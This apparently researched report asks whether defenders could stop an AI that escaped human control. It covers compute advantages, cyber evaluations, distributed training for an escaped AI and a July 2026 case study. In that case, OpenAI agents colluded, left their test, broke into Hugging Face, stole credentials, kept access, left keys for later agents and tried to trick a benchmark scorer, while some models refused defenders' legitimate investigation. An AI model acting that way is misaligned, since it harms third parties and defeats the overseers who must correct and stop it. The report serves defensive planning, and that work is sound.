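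Defenders could use AI tools in two ways. One is to release *digital vermin*, which would copy themselves onto machines wherever the escaped AI had spread and use up the computing power on pointless calculations. Vermin would need to break into computers, stay there and modify themselves to suit new systems. Ideally, they would also obey a kill switch. The self-spreading program that Guan and colleagues built has already broken into computers and stayed there, on a network of weakly defended machines. Vermeer is less sure that vermin could adapt fast enough to compete, because a sufficiently capable AI might learn to wipe them out. The AI might also find the kill switch and use it, but vermin without one could remain a problem long after the AI was gone. While they ran, vermin would also take computing power from the machines' lawful owners.

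*Hunter/killer AI* would find the escaped copies and delete them. It would have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects no system could do both. Requiring it to wait for permission at every step might make it too slow, but letting it act entirely by itself could create a second escaped AI.

Vermeer nevertheless thinks AI tools, though highly speculative, are more likely to work than the other two options. Because no reliable remedy is available, the paper puts the most emphasis on preventing such an escape and on planning with other countries before one happens.

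The best argument for the hunter is that it could have whole data centres to itself, while the escaped AI would have to find machines and break through their defences. Vermeer suggests that this might be enough to make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, provided that an AI's capability depends on its computing power.

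## How far extra computing power makes up for a weaker model

In the middle case for usable hardware, the defenders had 82 times as many chips as the escaped AI. If their best usable model is some months behind the escaped one but needs the same number of chips per copy, they can outperform the escaped AI on any kind of work where *r*, the number of their copies needed to match one escaped copy, is below 82. In tests from 2026, *r* was close to 1 for some kinds of work, while for others no number of copies seems to be enough.

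### Three ways to spend inference compute

A side with spare inference compute can let one copy of its model work longer on a task, so it can try more tools and recover from more mistakes. It can also run many copies on the same task and keep the best result, or split the task among them.

Splitting works well when the parts don't depend on each other, as when 82 copies check 10,000 servers for the same flaw. Steps that have to happen in order limit the gain. If such steps make up 10% of a job, 82 copies finish it only about nine times as fast as one copy would:

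1 / (0.1 + 0.9/82) ≈ 9

Breaking into a network is largely a chain of such steps, because each machine an attacker takes over opens the way to the next. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had AI agents attack a simulated company network containing 27 flags, pieces of text that prove an attacker got in. Claude Opus 4.6 legitimately captured 14 flags whether it worked alone, could launch helper copies, or could lead a team that shared messages. The older Opus 4.5 never captured more than 8, though technical failures ended most of its runs early.

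Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models the same total number of tokens either for one long run or for ten runs a tenth as long (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). With ten runs, a task counted as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the tokens into ten runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to change real software step by step, the rate rose only from 67% to 70%. Short runs on such tasks often end before the agent has made useful progress. Newer models gained less from the split, and a few did better with one long run.

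### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87, of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The escaped AI can try repeatedly too. If its chance per attempt is *q*, the two sides are level when the defenders make *r* attempts for each of its own, where

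*r* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Weaker model's chance per attempt | Stronger model's chance per attempt | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 6.6 |
| 2% | 50% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 693 |
| 0% | 50% | infinite |

An 82-to-1 advantage is more than enough in the first three rows and far too small in the fourth. However, the formula applies only if attempts are independent and somebody can tell when one has succeeded.

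Repeated attempts by one model are only partly independent, because it can't solve some tasks however many times it tries. Suppose the 2% average comes from a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts then solve about 49% of the tasks, compared with 87% if every task had a 2% chance, and further attempts add almost nothing.

Real models behave much more like this second case. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 500 software repairs. It succeeded on 67.0% with one attempt. If its chance of success had been 67% on every task, eight attempts would have produced at least one correct repair for 99.99% of them. Eight attempts actually did so for 79.0% of the tasks, and sixteen attempts for 79.2%.

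Making several attempts also requires a way to pick out the correct one. Without access to the hidden tests that decided success, the automatic selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 76.4%, most of the way to the 79.0% that perfect selection would have given. This matched the published score of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. But running the smaller model eight times and selecting an attempt cost about $1.10 per task, roughly the same as the larger model's reported $1.05.

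How well a model selects among candidate repairs depends on how much of the code it can see. When the selector could look through the code surrounding another model's repairs, its success rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, even though the candidate repairs were the same.

Where the check makes mistakes, it caps what repetition can achieve. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts are correct and that 5% of the wrong ones also pass the check. Of the attempts that pass, only

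0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

are correct, and more attempts don't change this share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the wrong answers of weaker models pass programming tests more often. In many cases a weak model could therefore not match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model, even with an unlimited budget. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives an example of the widening gap between finding an answer and recognising it. As a small model's attempts at mathematics problems increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Two common ways of choosing an answer could not keep up, and such methods stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

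### How weaker models fared in AISI's hacking tests

In summer 2026 AISI tested how far two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The 70 short tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

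For the long attacks, AISI used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack. Across both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

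The open-weight models were also cheaper. The first row of the table compares each pair only on tasks that both models always solved.

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |

A defender could complete about 2.5 tasks with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A defender can therefore use weaker models to do many more tasks cheaply, if the models can do those tasks reliably. These ratios are based on advertised prices, though, and if the closed models sell at a higher profit margin, the saving in computing power is smaller than the saving in money.

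On the long attack, GLM-5.2 did not get past some steps even with more tokens. Ten runs are too few to show whether a model can never complete a step or only rarely does. If the model had a 1% chance of getting past a step in each run, it would have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 56% chance in 82 runs. AISI also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the necessary hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

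Better software around the model might help if it loses track of its plan. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that on a programming benchmark, an older model with the best available tools and instructions matched or beat a model one generation newer with only basic ones. The advantage from better tools and instructions was largest in late 2024 and had shrunk by the end of the period.

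It is harder to make up for a missing skill with extra computing power. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not solve at all and by solving difficult tasks more reliably. Savings in tokens were less consistent. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the 100-million-token limit, while three of the five models tested were still improving when they reached it.

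When both models can finish the attack, *r* can be small. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Those rates give the 2.6 in the first row of the earlier table, though the margin of error is wide with ten attempts per model.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A larger limitation is that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model can make a hundred mistakes and lose only the tokens it used, so the tests probably overstate what an attacker could achieve through repeated attempts on a monitored network.

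### What five times the tokens bought

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, measured how much a single model gains from working longer. It used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate models' time horizons, which, like METR's, are the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

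Lyptus also found that since 2024 this length had doubled every 5.7 months at a fixed budget. The larger budget was therefore worth about ten months of progress:

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

At that rate, defenders whose model is ten months behind could catch up by giving it five times as many tokens, which looks easy with 82 times the hardware.

The escaped AI can also let its copies think longer. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a stronger model may pull further ahead when both sides use more tokens. An AI with little hardware can still concentrate it on a few important tasks. Instead of spreading its tokens over 100 tasks, it can use them all on one, which then gets 100 times as many. The defenders' extra hardware then mostly lets them do more tasks at once, and they may not know which task the AI has picked.

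Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the performance of seven models rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute they used, with no plateau in the range tested. So going from 10 million to 100 million tokens helps only as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. An 82-to-1 advantage in compute is worth slightly less than two tenfold increases.

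### Why attack and defence reward numbers differently

AISI and Lyptus tested models on attacking, but much of the defenders' work would be investigation. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on both under the same spending limits. For attack, the models tried to solve 39 hacking puzzles, and for defence, they answered 31 questions about two past intrusions by searching recorded network data.

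| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: puzzles solved | 86.4% | 76.2% |
| Attack: average tool calls per attempt | 145 | 24 |
| Defence: share of points | 73.0% | 93.9% |
| Defence: total tool calls | 4,450 | 603 |

The cheap model beat the expensive one in attack by trying more things, but it did much worse in defence despite making seven times as many tool calls. Doubling its defensive budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per question added only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra spending on a puzzle gives a model more chances to recover from a false start, whereas in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the model has missed the key evidence.

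This evidence against defence by numbers is only suggestive. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive questions when it spent more than $0.80 on each. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a message limit in 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher budget, so it could not always use the extra money. The questions are also old and public. GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% without access to the data, probably in part because they had memorised answers, and a larger budget doesn't improve a memorised answer.

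Defenders can also run many AI agents, as attackers do, to try to break into their own systems and fix what they find. Success is fairly easy to recognise, because an attack either works or it doesn't. In the experiments reported in Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), agents built more than 40 working attacks across six scenarios. Heelan expects that a group's hacking capacity will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI attackers don't have to be experts to be effective, and that defenders can match their scale only with offensive AI agents.

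Defenders have other advantages in this work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that they decide how their networks are built and can observe what happens on them. They can also test at leisure, with full access, and a failed test uses up only computing power, whereas an intruder's failed attempt may expose it. But the attacker chooses when and where to strike and can get in through a single weakness the defenders failed to close.

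A simple model shows how these advantages combine. Suppose that a system has 50 flaws and that one full search by either side has a 5% chance of finding each. An attacker's first search then finds at least one flaw 92% of the time. If *m* is the number of flaws, the chance that defenders find them all in *n* searches is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*m*

Defenders have about a 74% chance of finding every flaw with 100 searches, and a 99.8% chance with 200. If they fix everything they find in 100 searches, the attacker's first search succeeds only about 1.5% of the time. Extra computing power therefore helps defenders a great deal if they use it before the attack.

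Defenders lose their advantage if even one flaw is beyond their model's ability to find. That flaw stays open however often they search, and a stronger attacker with a 30% chance of finding it in each search has a 97% chance of finding it within ten searches. Defenders would then have to rely on further barriers inside the network or on noticing the intruder.

Self-testing is harder in practice than the model suggests, because it still needs human work and the strongest models may refuse to help. AISI used AI agents with inside access to check its own cloud systems and found faulty settings, but it reports that methods requiring more human effort gave clearer and more useful results. People would also have to fix the flaws, and running more copies of a model may not speed that up. As for refusals, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of them and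 solved 9.4%, then solved 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Defenders who arrange verified access before an escape could avoid having to rely on weaker models.

### Strong attackers against weaker AI defenders

Most hacking tests have no AI defender. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that attack-only tests leave out the help AI gives defenders.

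Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI defenders into simulated networks and had Opus 4.6 attack the networks for an hour at a time. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by the researchers' own company. When alias2-mini attacked eight undefended networks, it captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67.

As a defender, however, the small model did as well as the large one on both networks in the table, except for a one-flag difference in a single run.

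| Flags captured by Opus 4.6 | No defender | Defender on one machine | All machines defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Network of 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

For this work *r* was about 1, because the small model was able to secure known machines and the defender had full access to the machines it protected. The defender's success depended on how many machines it covered. When it protected only one, the attacker bypassed that machine. One central agent with access to every machine did as well as 30 separate agents, and with Opus 4.6 as the defender, the central agent cost $1.31 while the separate agents cost $63.

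The defence succeeded partly because it was so drastic. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. That stops an intruder, but a hospital or a bank could not operate that way for long.

The small model, alias2-mini, did worse on a more realistic company network of about 20 machines, even though the defenders had a 30-minute head start. It noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same result as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and advanced a third as fast. In an exercise modelled on military intelligence, both defenders kept the attacker out of all 16 machines, though existing protections accounted for much of alias2-mini's success.

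On the company network, the small model had more information than the attacker and detected the attacker quickly, but then made poor decisions. More copies of the same model would probably have repeated many of those mistakes. Defenders could prepare for some of them, for instance by having ordinary software replace passwords when an alarm goes off. Avoiding mistakes nobody had foreseen would still require a model or person with better judgement.

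## A stronger model against a weaker defender: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, a contest somewhat like those Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues staged in simulated networks took place on a real one. About 700 AI agents on OpenAI's hardware, most of them running an internal research model, attacked Hugging Face while trying to score well on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Hugging Face drove them out and then reconstructed what they had done, relying partly on a model that was almost certainly weaker than theirs.

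### How strong the attackers were

OpenAI (2026) called the research model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol led Epoch's index later that month, so the research model was probably stronger than anything the public could use. OpenAI later said that the two models were comparable in scale and that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI has not published a general capability score for the research model, so the size of its lead is unknown.

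METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best figures on the attackers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. That share is weak evidence of the two models' relative skill, because nobody has published how many agents ran each one.

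METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. They also got in each other's way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that another's programs were blocking its work and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On the busiest day, 11 July, the attackers took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. SANS, which trains security staff, notes that each of the early probes looked too minor to trigger a response. The agents could therefore fail many times without being stopped on a monitored company's network, as agents can on a simulated network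 without defenders.

The agents may not have needed the research model's extra ability. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the break-in took no more hacking skill than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a central step of the attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but it may have had help from the other agents' messages, and its attempts to go further failed. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, Hugging Face judged that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have found them. The case shows that an escaped AI can be stronger than any released model, but a released model with its safeguards off might have carried out much the same attack.

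### Who noticed, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's forensic report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | Staff trace an alert to the hacking tests and let them continue |
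| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on production servers | |
| 13 July | Security staff cut network access; last recorded action at 14:14 UTC | |
| 16 July | Discloses the break-in, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to stop the tests |
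| 20 July | Tells OpenAI it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and makes the connection |
| 21 July | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion about 46 hours after the agents first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI had better models and far more hardware, but it didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

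During that week, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and concludes that it would have caused an international crisis. Players in RAND's exercise faced a similar week of uncertainty. In the July attack, the uncertainty ended when OpenAI followed up an alert on its own systems and found the stolen credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. If the model had been running from copied weights on rented machines, there might have been no such alert and no developer looking for those files.

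### What the defenders' AI did

The first warning came from AI but didn't reach people quickly enough. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that links between several of those alerts revealed the break-in. TechTrenches reports that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. According to noze, nobody raised the alerts' priority as they should have, so nobody had a full picture of the attack while it was happening. Much of the attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

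Staff ended the intrusion by cutting off network access, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the stolen credentials. They didn't need to be better hackers than the agents, because they owned the machines and could take away the agents' access. A defender's ability to do this is a large part of the value of inside access. The ratio *r* doesn't capture this advantage, because the two sides are doing different work.

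Hugging Face then had to find out what the attacking agents had touched. It ran its own agents, based on the open-weight model GLM-5.2, over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The logs were hard to analyze because, according to SANS, they were full of the attacking agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malicious software. The attackers had also disguised their traffic, and noze reports that decoding it revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had. Any stolen password that the defenders missed could have let the attackers back in, so this work helped to keep them out.

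GLM-5.2 did not detect the attack, however, and the public accounts don't credit it with the decision to cut access. Hugging Face has not named the model that sorts its alerts. The case shows that a weaker model can be good enough to read an intruder's records when it has all the logs and nobody is interfering. METR's experience suggests that stronger models don't make such work easy. Its investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to study roughly 1,300 agent transcripts, and they described the AI agents that did much of the reading as often unreliable.

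Almost all the evidence on the defence comes from the two companies. METR and Redwood Research looked at the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the damage and the effectiveness of safeguards.

### Refusals and trusted access

Hugging Face's staff tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models before GLM-5.2, but those models refused a large part of the work, according to Forlini. Hugging Face says that the providers' filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

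OpenAI had weakened its own models' safeguards for the test, so the agents faced no such obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked with few restraints, while ordinary customers could use it only with the usual filters. AISI later estimated that the model Hugging Face ended up with was four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. Part of that gap came from the refusals, since Hugging Face was already using better models.

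Hugging Face points out that, because it ran its own model, the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. If it had used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, it would also have been asking a copy of one of the attackers to investigate the attack, though the company did not know this at the time.

By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security workers. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* describes how the programme checks applicants' identities and then gives them a model tuned to allow more security work, such as reverse-engineering unknown software. The programme was by then expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Hugging Face should now be able to use some of the strongest controlled models if it is attacked again. Its admission came eight days after the agents' last action, too late for the urgent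 part of the July attack.

Such access has limits. OpenAI's decision does not affect Anthropic's models, which were the ones that had refused, although Anthropic runs its own programme. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* notes that these programmes often cover only some of a provider's models. They may leave out the newest models, which a defender would most want against an escaped frontier model. A provider could also withdraw a model in the middle of an emergency, as OpenAI did with its most capable ones in September. Both SANS and Hugging Face advise defenders to have a tested model ready beforehand, and SANS adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute.

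Only an open-weight model is safe from being withdrawn, so the incident has become part of a wider argument about open weights. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance to promote open security tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models might in some cases help attackers more than defenders, and that testing before release should settle the question. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Amodei's concern applies most strongly to human criminals, who may have nothing better than an open model. An AI that escapes from a leading developer is already more capable than an open model, so in that case an open model helps the defence more than the attack.

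### How far the case applies to other escapes

The agents ran on OpenAI's own hardware throughout, and neither company has reported that the agents copied any weights. OpenAI could therefore stop all of them, though not quickly. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it was still shutting down a version it had missed.

Hugging Face removed the agents from its own network but could do nothing more to stop them. From 13 July other agents turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could end the escape, because the weights were on its machines. If the weights had been on machines outside the company, no one could have ended it, and the agents could have moved on to one target after another.

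The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face intervened. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on the 11th to 3,892 on the 12th, so Hugging Face may have faced a much smaller attack by the time it cut access on the 13th.

The agents' aims also made them easier opponents. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but, in Greenblatt's account, only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. According to Forlini, they ran every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services as a simulation that changed nothing. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. A defender could not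 count on any of this from an AI that wanted to escape human control.

There is no sign that the agents tried to secure hardware of their own or to keep themselves running after the test. They did try to keep their access to Hugging Face's systems, which noze lists among their activities on the last day. An AI can also leave later agents a way back in, even if it isn't trying to keep itself running. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's storage and used it to become administrators again.

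Hugging Face stopped the agents only after they had taken much of what they were looking for. The agents reached five datasets connected with the benchmark and a related one, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file almost 21 hours before their last recorded action. None of it improved their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI's scorer worked. If they had been after model weights or money, a defence that took two days might have come too late.

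## Whether an escaped AI could improve itself faster than its rivals improve

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days with weights that never changed. An AI that stayed free for months would face rivals whose models kept improving. Unless it improved too, it would lose any lead it had when it escaped.

### What each kind of improvement needs

The improvement that needs the least compute is for the AI to write better tools, instructions and memory for its copies, without changing its weights. This takes only inference compute, so the servers it already runs on would be enough. In AISI's tests, good tools could make up for about one model generation, but an AI from a leading developer probably has them already, and its rivals can improve theirs in the same way.

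Further training changes the weights themselves. Trying out a new training method can take little compute. When Epoch AI asked models to invent one, it gave each of them 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which 64 H100s would supply in two days. Applying a method to a very large model is harder, because training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with half a byte to run a compressed model. The 10-trillion-parameter model that can run on 63 H100s would need about 2,000 for full training. The AI could avoid most of this extra memory use by freezing its weights and training a small add-on, but that limits how much it can change.

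AI has already done some of this work. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, another OpenAI model. Someone replied that, as they understood it, Sol's task was small.

Training a successor from scratch takes far more hardware. A run that uses 100,000 H100s for three months would take two and a half years on 10,000 of them and almost 400 years on 64.

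Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that escaped agents might keep improving and become extremely dangerous only after months or years. They set a threshold for when AI can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year using "little compute", which they define as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. A hundred runs of the size above would take 250 years on 10,000 chips, so an AI could pass the threshold inside a large company and still lack the hardware to improve itself that quickly after escaping.

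### Training on scattered machines

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights, so they need very fast connections. DiLoCo, or distributed low-communication training, reduces this communication by dividing the chips into groups called islands. Each island trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, then the islands average their changes and continue from the shared result. With 100 steps between exchanges, the islands communicate about a hundredth as often. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), longer gaps produce a worse model, because the copies drift apart and their average becomes a worse approximation of what tightly linked chips would have learned.

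*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this trade-off with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight islands, at ordinary home broadband speeds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steps between exchanges | Time chips spend working at 100 megabits per second | At 200 megabits per second | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 53% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 85% | 22.67 |
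| 1,000 | 85% | 92% | 28.17 |

An AI with slow connections would therefore have to accept either idle chips or a weaker model. Faster links remove much of the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre. Different groups of machines could use different generations of chips, and losing one group delayed the shared update without stopping the run. Both features would suit an AI using a mixture of rented and stolen machines.

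However, the 12-billion-parameter model is about 1/800 the size of the 10-trillion-parameter example. Each island has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. At the larger size, that takes about 2,000 H100s, so 10,000 chips would make only five islands. Without compression, each island would have to send about 20 terabytes per exchange, which takes nine hours at 5 gigabits per second and more than 18 days at 100 megabits per second. For now, scattered machines look useful for improving small models but poorly suited to building a frontier successor.

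### Research labour and experiments

Hardware for the final training run is only part of the cost, since somebody first has to work out what to train and how. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic model of this research:

speed of progress = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of a developer's algorithms, *K* is its computing power for experiments, *L* is its research labour and θ is a constant. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, because twice as many researchers working at once seldom discover twice as much.

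*F* combines labour and experiments into one amount of research effort. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well one can replace the other. Suppose the two count equally at first, and a developer then multiplies its labour by 100 without adding computing power for experiments. With an elasticity of 0, its research effort doesn't grow, because every new idea has to wait for a test. At 0.5 the effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. At 1 it grows tenfold. At 2.58 it grows about 35-fold, because good researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments.

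Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the second estimate was not statistically different from zero.

The two estimates differ because models grew while chips got cheaper. As computing power got cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for researchers. But the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than pay did, and companies did not replace such experiments with people. The data can't show which view is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of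 training compute. As they acknowledge, this assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate close to zero could be badly wrong.

The dispute matters most for an *intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms let more AI researchers run, and those researchers find even better algorithms. If labour and computing power are good substitutes, this can happen on a fixed stock of chips as long as φ + λ is above 1. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), whom Whitfill and Wu cite, found this possible, but their evidence was mixed. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, φ alone has to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to start an explosion.

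### Research labour that runs on chips

An escaped AI would have to divide its chips between AI labour and experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, that would pay for 25 to 40 H100s running around the clock. An escaped AI with 10,000 H100s could therefore match the AI use of perhaps 250 to 400 such researchers, with no chips left for experiments. The true number is probably higher, because list prices include a profit.

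This makes the elasticity less important than it first appears. If an escaped AI has 1% of its rival's chips and divides them between AI labour and experiments in the same way, it has 1% of each, and therefore 1% of the research effort at any elasticity. The elasticity still affects how much a cleverer model helps, because cleverness adds labour without adding chips for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and experiments weighted equally, unlimited skill would raise the escaped AI's research effort only from 1% to 2% of its rival's. One way round this limit is to learn more from very small experiments, which would amount to having more of them.

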